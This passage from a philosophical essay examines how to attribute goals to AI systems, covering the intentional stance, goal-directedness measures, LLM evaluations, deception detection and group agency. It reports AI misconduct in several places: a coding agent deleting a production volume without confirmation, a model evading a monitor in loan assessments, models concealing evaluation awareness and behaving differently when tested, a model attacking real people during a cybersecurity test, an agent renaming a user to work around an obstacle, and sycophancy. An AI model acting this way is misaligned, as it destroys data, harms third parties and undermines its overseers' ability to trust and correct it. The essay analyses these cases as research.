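| Goal only | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Goal and room | 73 | 16 | 89 |

The fullest description gives the lowest total number of bits, but only because there are enough data. Over 20 choices with the same percentages, mentioning the goal and the room would take 16 bits and save only 5. The saving outweighs the added bits after about 60 choices. If the shared list had a million goals instead of 16, naming one would take 20 bits, and even 100 choices would be too few. But the observer names the goal only once, so over thousands of choices the length of the list hardly matters.

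None of this explains why the mouse does so badly in the cellar. Perhaps it smells of cats there and the mouse has lost interest in cheese, or perhaps the damp stops the mouse from smelling the cheese.

### The maximum-entropy measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, gave Dennett's idea a general mathematical form that later researchers have built on or disputed. They measure how well an observer could predict a system's choices by supposing that it optimises a given utility function. A utility function identifies the best choice but not how often an imperfect agent will make it. So for each average utility the agent could achieve, they use the most random policy that achieves it, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Using the most random policy keeps the observer from assuming anything about the agent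 beyond the goal and how well the agent achieves it.

For a single choice, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]).

Here s is the situation, d is the choice, and E[U | d, s] is the utility that the agent can expect from that choice. The sum runs over all the available choices d′. The number β measures how reliably the agent pursues U. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best option more and more often. A negative β describes an agent that works against U. The score compares the best-fitting of these policies with a guess that treats all n options as equally likely:

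MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)].

The plain π is the agent's actual policy, so E_π is an average over what the agent does. For a series of choices, the measure is the sum of the terms.

The mouse in their example heads for the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives exactly 80%. With natural logarithms, the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. In bits, that is 0.28 out of 1. The mouse with two rooms scores 0.12 bits per choice for the goal of getting cheese, which matches the 12 bits saved over 100 choices. It scores 0.27 bits for the goal of getting cheese in the kitchen.

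MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utilities does not change the score, and that an agent always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the maximum score, because consistent avoidance, like consistent pursuit, is unlikely to be an accident. They note that a minus sign would distinguish avoidance from pursuit.

They tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid to a target square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it off course. The score dropped towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. When they enlarged the target, the score for reaching it also fell, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aim. But the score stayed high when a program searched for the best-fitting utility function. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so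 a narrower goal than the one they had rewarded described its behaviour better. An observer who relied on that fit could predict where the agent would go while being wrong about what its designers had rewarded.

One weakness of the measure is that it compares a goal only with random guessing. Dennett ruled out the lectern as an intentional system because treating it as one added nothing to what people already knew. A goal attribution should likewise have to predict behaviour better than the best rival explanation. If the experimenter always hangs a lamp above the cheese, a mouse that is drawn to light by reflex gets the maximum score for wanting cheese.

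The score also depends on which outcomes the observer thinks to measure. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it produces. They avoid the problem by leaving actions out of the utility function. They mention that one could instead apply a penalty for complicated goals, like the 4-bit penalty in the mouse example. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues had already given simpler utility functions more weight when estimating the probability that something was an agent and not "just a device".

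### No cheese, and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first example is a mouse in a room without cheese. Nothing the mouse does brings it closer to cheese, so it behaves no differently when looking for cheese than when wandering about, and its maximum-entropy goal-directedness score is zero. They argue that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that room, so every behaviour counts as equally directed towards cheese.

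MacDermott and colleagues say people should read the score as a measure of evidence. On that reading, a tie at zero is the right answer. An experimenter can't tell whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it in a room without any, but can put some in to find out.

The next example has two mice. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and both move at the same moment. If one walks away from the cheese, the other must work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and a bluffing mouse will have anticipated this reasoning. Because each decision depends on the other, the arrows in a causal diagram form a loop, and the measure works only on diagrams without loops. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but an observer who uses them must assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number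 of possible decisions.

Part of this difficulty arises because each mouse reacts to a choice that the other is still making. If each reacts to the other's previous move instead, the loop disappears. An observer who wants to predict only one mouse can also record how the other behaves and treat it as part of the surroundings, at least until its habits change. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the existing measures work badly for agents that influence one another. But, as they concede, the mice could still have goals even if an observer cannot do the calculation.

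Their best objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse may want cheese, this piece of cheese, cheese now, protein, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to any goal's description gives a description of a different goal, and they see no general way to tell which of the two a system has.

Counting bits gives a partial answer. An observer should add a condition to a goal when it saves more bits in describing the behaviour than it takes to state, as "in the kitchen" does for the mouse with two rooms. A condition that has never affected the behaviour fails this test, although it may matter a great deal later. "Finish the task" and "finish the task unless someone objects" describe an AI agent equally well until someone objects. Researchers can arrange for someone to object, but they cannot test every possible condition.

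### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks with artificial data. They then trained another program, called a probe, to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The probe did no better than chance, even when they made it more flexible. They conclude that goals have no unique signature in the weights, because many different sets of weights can perform the same task.

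They admit that the probe may explain the result, since every learning program finds some patterns more easily than others. The tasks are also poor stand-ins for goals. A network that sorts points into two groups does nothing to bring about an outcome in the world, so it has no goal by Bengio and colleagues' definition. And because the two tasks used different data, a researcher could probably have identified each network's task by giving it points of both kinds and looking at its answers. The experiment is therefore evidence against reading goals directly from raw weights, but not against measuring them by behaviour. Dennett never expected a given goal to correspond to a single mechanism.

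Whether the larger conclusion holds depends on what "objective" means. The score depends on which outcomes and candidate goals an observer considers, much as a car's speed depends on a frame of reference but can still be measured. Two observers who agree on the outcomes and candidate goals will get the same score, and neither can make the goal of getting the cheese predict what the mouse does in the cellar.

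Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful when researchers state their assumptions. They would rather simulate many agents in realistic environments and watch how goal-directed behaviour develops, without assuming that anything inside the agents represents a goal. Dennett could have welcomed this, since a simulation produces more behaviour to predict, and an observer still has to find a short description of that behaviour.

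### Willingness and ability

To find out what is wrong in the cellar, an experimenter could check separately whether the mouse can smell cheese there. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did something similar with language models. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a goal it has been given, and they calculate

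GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result it would get by acting at random, and R_c is the best result it could get by fully using its abilities. A model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, even if it is weak, and a strong model that doesn't scores less.

The models worked with three to five toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement was off by around 10%, and the researchers told them that repeated measurements would help. To estimate R_c, the researchers separately asked each model to find the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated a builder that made errors of that size but otherwise chose perfectly. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the simulated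 builder reached 17 centimetres and the model reached 16.5, the model would score 0.75, because it gained 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres over random choice.

In another task, the models received the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version they also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted them with a passage from Wikipedia. A final task combined all of this with the noisy measurements.

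Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. The PocketOS agent similarly wrote afterwards that it had guessed when it should have checked.

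Goal-directedness also differed from skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but they did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers. The models' ranking by goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across tasks, and it mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

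The models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method should stay useful for longer, but "unwilling" may be the wrong word for what it detects. Developers may have trained some of the models to keep their output short and finish promptly, in which case a model that skips measurements is pursuing another goal. The researchers acknowledge this and stress that they measured only how hard a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They also have to assume that a model tries harder at a small job than at a large one. They found that models did not measure less on larger tasks simply because those tasks were longer.

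### Two unknowns

The block tasks specify the goal in advance. Researchers who want to catch a model deceiving people don't know its goal, and often don't know its beliefs either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explicitly adopt the intentional stance and describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which an observer who knows two can make a reasonable guess at the third. People know roughly what dogs want, so if a dog leaves a sausage alone, they can guess that it thinks someone is watching. With a language model, observers see only the actions, and many combinations of belief and desire would fit them.

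One set of test prompts tells a model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, and also described its own stiff posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The reply is consistent with a model that believed it was talking to the president and wanted to deceive them, but also with one that believed it was writing fiction and wanted to write a good scene.

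Follow-up questions can separate some of these pairs. When the researchers asked Gemini to guess the job of whoever would write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. After they told it to stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini. In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. They think the prompt had changed what the model believed, in which case it was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

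Even when a model misleads someone, an observer still has to decide whether it acted from strategy or habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could tell.

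Agents may be easier to study than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. A chatbot's only actions are its words, so when it makes two contradictory statements, an observer has no obvious way to choose between them.

### Looking inside the model

If behaviour leaves both beliefs and goals uncertain, researchers can look for them inside the model. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how much this can add. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that studying a model's internal workings can expose faults that test scores miss and can predict problems. They want claims about those workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed that researchers keep a log of what a system believes and wants. The Decoder reports that he considers a complete log practically impossible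 but partial ones feasible, and that he traces the idea to Davidson's work on interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. Friedman and Duede (2026) reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching parts of a model with beliefs and desires are too fragile to rely on for this.

One experiment combines both kinds of evidence and partly supports each side. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids with walls. The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but did equally well when the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

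They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. It is still accurate to describe the model as trying to reach the goal square, and the description improves if we add that it is also drawn to keys.

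The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal close to their real positions. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed grid had been accurate. This may mean that the model was often heading for the goal but was mistaken about where things were.

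Attributing a false belief can make almost any goal fit a model's behaviour, so the internal map is useful as separate evidence of the belief. This evidence is weaker than the 58% suggests, because some wrong moves will look correct on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did (about 87% against 82.5%). The reconstruction did better only when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, which also means more moves could count as correct. The researchers interpret this result as planning under uncertainty.

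The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity to represent the goal or the model in a different position. This worked only when they changed every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They could read a map from the network, but that did not show where the model used it. For now, internal evidence can help an observer choose between attributions that fit the same behaviour, but it cannot replace behavioural evidence.

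### Flattery

Many chatbots flatter their users and agree with their mistakes, a tendency known as sycophancy. An observer who takes the design stance can say that training strengthens this tendency, because developers reward answers that people rate highly and people like agreement. An observer who takes the intentional stance says that the chatbot wants the user's approval and believes that agreeing will win it. Smith and colleagues lean towards the design stance here, since they expect developers to be able to measure sycophancy and reduce it by adjusting the training. Everitt and colleagues give an intentional explanation, listing sycophancy among the means that an AI system might use to pursue a longer-term goal.

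Both accounts could be right about where sycophancy comes from, because training can instil either a habit of agreeing or a goal of pleasing. The habit and the goal predict different behaviour once agreement stops winning approval. Suppose a user says that flattery is annoying and that they would most welcome a reply that finds the error in a proof, and clearly means it. A chatbot with a habit of agreeing will probably praise the proof anyway, whereas one with a goal of pleasing will look for the error. Smith and colleagues describe a similar test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who has obviously stopped believing it, it has probably learned a trick without understanding what the owner thinks.

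One honest criticism of a proof would not show whether a chatbot has the goal of pleasing people, because training may also have taught it to criticise when asked. Under Bennett's unity condition, the intentional explanation applies only if the chatbot pleases people in many unrelated ways, for example by agreeing with one user, arguing with another and concealing a failed test from someone who would be disappointed. Without evidence of such a range, the design stance explains ordinary flattery more simply.

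Whether a chatbot flatters users out of habit or because it wants approval matters to developers. Penalising examples of flattery should weaken a habit, but a chatbot that wanted approval might learn to flatter people in ways the developers don't notice. Smith and colleagues likewise worry about deliberate deception, because a model that understands its situation could try to subvert the training meant to correct it. Either kind of flattery can harm users. Smith and colleagues cite concerns that overly agreeable chatbots may reinforce delusions in vulnerable people, which can happen without the chatbot having any goal.

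### When the model suspects a test

A mouse behaves much the same whether or not it knows it is in an experiment. Current language models can often tell when they are in one. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor such systems are weakening.

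A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the institute's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion. Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. An observer who relied on what the models said would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

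Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. A model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they added such awareness. Anthropic used tools that read the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 to look for cases in which awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic doesn't report how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

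A model's beliefs about its surroundings can be hard to establish even after it has acted. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with bad arguments, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

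Smith and colleagues had hoped that an agent's actions would help settle what it believes. Here the model's actions contradict its answers, and several explanations remain. The model may not have believed its answer, it may have cared more about finishing the task than about the harm, or the question may have prompted a thought it would not otherwise have had. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says it thinks it is in a simulation.

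An observer can still take the intentional stance towards a model that behaves better when it suspects a test, by including the suspicion among the model's beliefs, just as the description of the mouse can include the room. But researchers collect most of their evidence from tests. If the kitchen stands for the test and the cellar for ordinary use, an observer who has seen only the kitchen will expect the mouse to go to the cheese 90% of the time in the cellar too. A code based on that expectation needs about 87 bits for the 50 choices in the cellar, whereas a code that attributes no goal to the mouse needs only 50.

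## Levels of description and the boundaries of a system

An observer has to describe more than the mouse to predict what it does in both rooms. The observer can treat the room as part of the surroundings, or treat the mouse, the room and the person who puts out the cheese as one system. This choice sets the system boundary, which separates the system from its surroundings. Grain is the amount of detail in the description, and it can change while the boundary stays the same, as when an observer describes the same mouse first as a mass of nerve cells and then as an animal that wants cheese. People use "different levels" for both kinds of difference, so someone who says that goal-based and network accounts are true at different levels still has to specify whether the accounts differ in boundary, grain or both.

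### Grain and boundary

Anyone who describes the PocketOS deletion has to make both choices.

| What the description covers | Physical stance | Design stance | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Currents flow through chips | A network computes the next piece of text | The model is trying to finish a task |
| The model with Cursor's program, the token and Railway's API | Signals pass between data centres | A program sends a command and the API executes it without confirmation | A coding agent is trying to clear a credential mismatch |
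| The companies and their staff | People and machines move about | Procedures govern tokens and backups | Railway wants engineers to be able to automate their work |

The descriptions in each row cover the same things at different levels of detail, as Dennett's three stances do. The system's boundary widens from the top of the table to the bottom, and network accounts mostly move toward the wider boundaries.

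Within a row, the finest description determines the others. If every current in every chip is the same in two runs of the model, and the surroundings are also the same, the model can't be trying to finish the task in one run and to sabotage it in the other. An engineer who traces the currents therefore has no reason to reject a claim about the task.

Nothing similar holds between rows. An engineer could record every current in the model's chips up to the moment it produced the command and still not know whether the access token allowed deletions. If it hadn't, the recording could have been identical, but the database would have survived. So reconciling circuits with goals doesn't settle whether the goal that matters belongs to the model, to the model with its tools, or to a company.

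The choice of level and the choice of boundary affect each other. As with Dennett's soft-drink machine, what an internal state means can depend on the system's surroundings. The claim that the PocketOS agent wanted to delete a staging volume refers to PocketOS's staging environment, which lies outside the model. An observer who takes the intentional stance therefore has to mention some of the surroundings, even when drawing the boundary around the model.

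### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, propose that people state exactly what they are observing before they argue about it. They define an observable as a variable with a stated set of possible values and a stated feature of the system that it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A wine taster's set might include colour, acidity and fruit, while a buyer's might include vintage, supplier and price, and both can describe the same bottle correctly.

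They also define how levels fit together. A pedestrian describes a traffic light as red, amber or green, while an engineer gives the wavelength. Each wavelength the light can produce belongs to just one colour, so colour is a function of wavelength, but not the reverse. This makes the idea of grain precise. Given fixed surroundings, the state of a model's circuits determines its goal, if it has one, just as the wavelength determines the colour. But the state of the circuits doesn't determine the powers of a token.

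Floridi and Sanders also let one level extend another by adding observables, and the token's powers could be one of these. Their definition therefore covers changes in a system's boundary as well as changes in the amount of detail. This makes it useful for stating a disagreement, as long as people list their observables and don't just name a level.

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a system that can change its state in response to a stimulus, change its state without one, and change the rules that govern these changes. A program that learns meets all three conditions for a user who sees only what it does. A programmer who reads the code sees that it follows fixed rules, so at that level of abstraction it isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

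The user and the programmer disagree about whether the program's rules change because they mean different things by "rules." The user means the behavior the program has learned, which changes, and the programmer means the code that lets it learn, which doesn't. Once they specify which they mean, the disagreement ends, and we need not accept the strange conclusion that a company could stop its product from being an agent by publishing the code. Floridi and Sanders expect many disputes to be resolved this way. They deny that all levels of description are equally good, because people can compare them by how well each one uses the data and supports explanation and prediction. They classify Dennett's stances as three levels of abstraction, but complain that he left it unclear what each one assumes to exist.

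### What is left for goals to do

*Can AI systems have free will?*, by the philosopher Christian List (2025), uses levels of description to argue that AI systems could have free will even though they run on deterministic algorithms. List holds that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through states such as beliefs and goals. To the objection that an AI system is just a mechanism, he replies that a human being is also a biophysical system, yet we still need to mention people's reasons to explain why they vote as they do. In the same way, a true description of an AI system's algorithm does not refute a description of the system as an agent.

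List treats alternatives in the same way. The complete state of the chips may allow only one next step. But if we describe the agent only as wanting to clear a credential mismatch and believing that a volume belongs to staging, it could either delete the volume or ask first. He says the alternatives relevant to choice are those open at this coarser level. People who think freedom requires the physical world itself to be open will reject this, but they can still accept that the agent has a goal.

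A harder objection is the exclusion objection. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if a physical state is enough to cause an action, a mental state distinct from it plays no part in causing that action. Otherwise every action would have two sufficient causes, like the death of someone hit by two fatal bullets at once. Such cases occur, but surely not whenever someone raises an arm. The objection applies equally to a language model. If the currents in the chips are enough to produce a command, the goal seems to play no part in causing it.

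List and the philosopher Peter Menzies replied in 2009 that a cause is something that makes a difference. On their account, a state M causes an action A if two conditions hold:

1. If M had been absent, A would not have happened.
2. If M had been present in other similar circumstances, A would still have happened.

An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo shows how this helps. A trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at anything red, then shows it a scarlet card, which it pecks. Scarlet fails the first condition because a card that wasn't scarlet might well have been another shade of red, and the pigeon would still have pecked. Red meets both conditions, so the coarser property is the cause, although nothing can be red without being some particular shade.

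The exact state of a model's circuits is like the shade. If one of the model's billions of numbers had differed in the tenth decimal place, the PocketOS agent would probably have sent the same command. But if the agent had not been trying to clear the mismatch, it would have had no reason to send that command.

The reply doesn't guarantee that goals are causes. If trivial changes in a prompt's wording make an agent with the same goal behave quite differently, the second condition fails, and the finer details explain the behavior better than the goal does. Researchers can test for this. When Arghal and colleagues rotated or mirrored their grids, the model reached its goal just as often, which is the kind of evidence that supports the second condition.

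Kim's supporters can object that this addresses a different question. They want to know what produces an action, and the electrical currents produce it regardless of what else makes a difference to it. But people who have to deal with an AI system mostly want to know what would have to change for it to act differently, and they can learn that from an account of difference-making.

List's argument is weaker when he borrows the idea of a control variable, a quantity that people can adjust to change an outcome systematically. He quotes the philosopher John Campbell's view that human actions have such variables at the psychological level but not at the physical level. It is usually easier to change what people do by informing or motivating them than by interfering with their brains. Engineers can change what a language model does either by telling it something or by retraining it, which changes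 its parameters directly. List leaves open which works better for a given system, and the answer may vary from task to task.

He is also stricter than Dennett about simple machines. He sees no need to treat a chess computer or a thermostat as a choice-making agent, because people can explain both well without mentioning choice. A more complex AI system might qualify if no other explanation were feasible in practice. This condition is hard to reconcile with his claim that agency is real and that a successful explanation is only evidence of it, because what is feasible depends on who is explaining. Nozick's Martians could explain human beings without mentioning choice as easily as they could explain thermostats.

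### Companies and teams

This leaves open where an agent ends. List considers an objection from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks that machines do not act on their own and that we should speak of human–robot collaborations, in which people initiate, supervise and manage what the robots do. List answers that a system may be an agent only during a task, much as an animal's agency is dormant while it hibernates. If he is right, the robot is an agent while it works. But the collaboration might be an agent too, and the argument about circuits and goals gives no reason to choose the robot over the collaboration.

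People already take the intentional stance towards organisations. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), Tollefsen argues that certain groups are literally intentional agents, and that social scientists have good reason to explain events by what groups believe and want. In *Organizations as true believers* (2002), she gives the example of the Ford Motor Company. If petrol prices rise, an observer can predict that Ford will offer discounts on its large vehicles by assuming that it wants to avoid losing money on them and believes that people will now buy fewer of them.

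A group can vote for something that none of its members personally supports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of politicians who vote for a ban under pressure from constituents. Such cases do not fit the view, which a sceptic could hold, that only Ford's managers have beliefs and desires and that "Ford wants" is shorthand for what most of them want. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who wrote a 2011 book on group agency, showed that groups can have trouble simply adding up their members' views. Suppose three directors agree to give an AI agent access to live data only if the agent is reliable and the backups are safe.

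| | Is the agent reliable? | Are the backups safe? | Should it get access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, a majority of directors thinks it holds, yet a majority opposes access. To be consistent, the company has to overrule one of these majorities. If it votes on the two conditions and acts on the result, it will grant access against the wishes of two of its three directors. An observer would predict this decision correctly by treating the company as a reasoner that sticks to its recorded judgments, but not by asking each director about access.

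Someone who knew all the directors' views and the voting rule could also predict the board's decision, as an engineer could predict a chess program's moves from its code. The exclusion objection therefore applies here too, with directors in place of circuits, and the same reply is available. If Ford replaced all its managers, it would probably still discount large cars when petrol became expensive.

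Directors, however, have purposes of their own, unlike circuits. *Explaining collective agency*, a defence of group agents, rejects the idea that an observer can ignore a company's inner workings the way we ignore the brain processes of a person we are trying to understand. A manager may steer company policy to increase their own bonus while everyone describes the policy as prudent, whereas neurons have no plans to consider. When a system's boundary takes in several agents, the intentional stance applies to the parts as well as to the whole, and their goals may conflict.

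Under the intentional stance, a team of people and machines can be an agent. Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues (2025), in *Extended Creativity*, describe people and AI systems so closely integrated that they form a single creative system. An observer could test whether such a pair has a goal of its own by checking whether attributing one to the pair predicts its work better than attributing a goal to the person and treating the software as a tool.

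Companies also come close to meeting the sociologists' standard of accountability. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who sue tobacco companies seem to presuppose that the companies literally intended what they did. Tollefsen's theory in *Interpreting Organizations* requires an agent to have a point of view from which it deliberates and takes responsibility. By contrast, Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) separates moral agency from responsibility. On that view, programs and organisations can do good or evil without having mental states or being responsible for what they did.

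### Degrees of agency

In 2002, the German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer proposed three levels, or degrees, of agency to account for both hinges and planners. At the lowest level, something acts by bringing about a change. At the next, it could also have acted differently. At the highest, intentions explain what it does. They applied this scale to both people and machines, and saw action as spread across the two.

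The scale includes Latour's actants without equating them with Dennett's chess player. PocketOS's token acted at the lowest level. A route planner that can choose between roads might reach the middle level. A coding agent reaches the highest level if its behaviour passes the tests for having a goal. A commuter who walks to the station without thinking may rank no higher than the route planner during that walk.

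Engineers have produced similar scales. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) grade systems by how they generate actions, represent the results, and adapt when the results change. A thermostat does not qualify because it cannot adapt, but an advanced robotic gripper can revise its grip after a failure. They rate a language model low on representing results because they think it has only learned which responses go with which prompts, whereas a human can imagine what would have happened otherwise.

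But they argue that a system of models, tools and people can have more agency than any of the models in it. The grade of agency therefore depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, and a model may rank low alone but higher with its tools. They mention a simulated workplace in which an agent could not find the user it needed, so it renamed another user to match. Their definition requires only this kind of freedom to choose the means, and someone else can set the goal.

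People are no easier to separate from their surroundings. Swarup (2025) observes in *Agency in the Age of AI* that people do some of their thinking with computers, so an attacker who corrupts a computer can interfere with that thinking. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's scale helps sociologists and engineers compare a hinge with a planner, but they still have to decide what counts as part of each system when they assign it a degree of agency.

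### Latour's flat world

Latour would object to any talk of levels. In *The whole is always smaller than its parts*, Latour, Jensen and colleagues (2012) reject the idea that social life has a level of individuals and a level of groups. They revive the theory of the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde (1843–1904), which used neither level, and argue that digital data now make it workable.

Their example is an online search for an academic whom they call Hervé C. The searcher starts with only his name, then learns that he teaches economics at the Paris School of Management, took his doctorate at Penn and has written about how corporate stakeholders vote. As the list of facts grows, fewer people fit it, until only he does. The list is his network, which they call "exactly the same level differently deployed". Someone who looks up the school instead gets another list, which includes him, and neither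 search moves up from a person to a structure.

The paper has its odd title because each academic has a long and particular profile, while the school consists of the few attributes that recur in many of them. Latour and colleagues say that if Hervé C. appeared more often than his school, he would be the institution. They think people believe in levels because information has been hard to get. Anyone who could not list all the academics had to speak of the school as something separate from them.

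Reconciling the two accounts by assigning them to different levels therefore assumes that the network is the context in which Cursor's agent acted, which Latour denies. For him, the token, the rules and the files all belong to the list that defines this agent, so anyone who settles its goal before examining them has ended the inquiry too early.

His argument concerns parts and wholes, though, so it bears mainly on boundaries. Latour and colleagues extend it to ants in a nest and cells in a body, which are also parts of something larger. Someone who says that a chess program is trying to win is describing its circuits again with most of the detail left out, not adding a second object above them. Latour and colleagues also regard levels as ways of moving through data rather than as separate regions of reality. Floridi and Sanders similarly doubt that reality comes in layers and apply levels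 only to descriptions. A reconciliation that claims only that there are different levels of description would avoid much of the objection.

Prediction is a greater obstacle, because Latour and colleagues openly give up simulation and prediction in order to describe how profiles overlap. Attributing a goal helps people predict by leaving out details, and someone who values every detail will see that as a loss.

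Yet they allow exceptions. They accept that a two-level model can predict a wave passing round a stadium, because treating each spectator as excitable, active or passive is enough. They also accept that nobody can draw up individual profiles for the atoms in a gas, which are interchangeable. In both cases, differences between individuals hardly affect the outcome. List and Menzies need the same to be true of the many circuit states that could underlie one goal.

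Latour and colleagues make a partial exception for human groups, which they call the "1.5 level standpoint". People use instruments such as maps and accounts to picture the wholes they belong to, and these pictures overlap without merging into a single higher level. The directors' recorded judgments could be such an instrument. An observer can use them to predict what the company will do without supposing that it exists at a level above its members.

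Latour and colleagues also define a whole as whatever stays constant when the observer's viewpoint shifts. Many companies run the same AI model with different tools, rules and files. Whatever stays constant in the model's behavior across these setups would be a whole by this definition. It would also be a real pattern by Dennett's definition if it has a short description.

So a reconciliation with Latour is possible, but not in terms of levels. Anyone proposing it would have to say which people and devices a goal attribution covers, what they observed about those people and devices, and which of these could change without making the attribution false. Latour could agree to all this and still refuse to assume that the part that stays constant belongs to the model. If a tendency to delete things appeared only when Cursor's program ran the loop, it would belong to the model and the program together.

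## The argument that both accounts are right, premise by premise

Once people have said which system they mean and what they have observed about it, the argument for reconciling the two accounts rests on five premises.

1. A system has a goal if attributing that goal predicts its behaviour better than the available rivals do.
2. Arguments about AI risk need goals only in this sense.
3. Network accounts describe another pattern in the same events.
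4. Two patterns in the same events can both be real.
5. The two accounts do not disagree about what would happen.

If all five premises hold, both accounts are right. Dennett defended versions of the first and the fourth. The other three concern what writers on AI risk need, what network theorists describe, and what both groups would expect to happen, so whether they hold depends on what those people have written and on how AI systems behave.

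### Better than which rivals?

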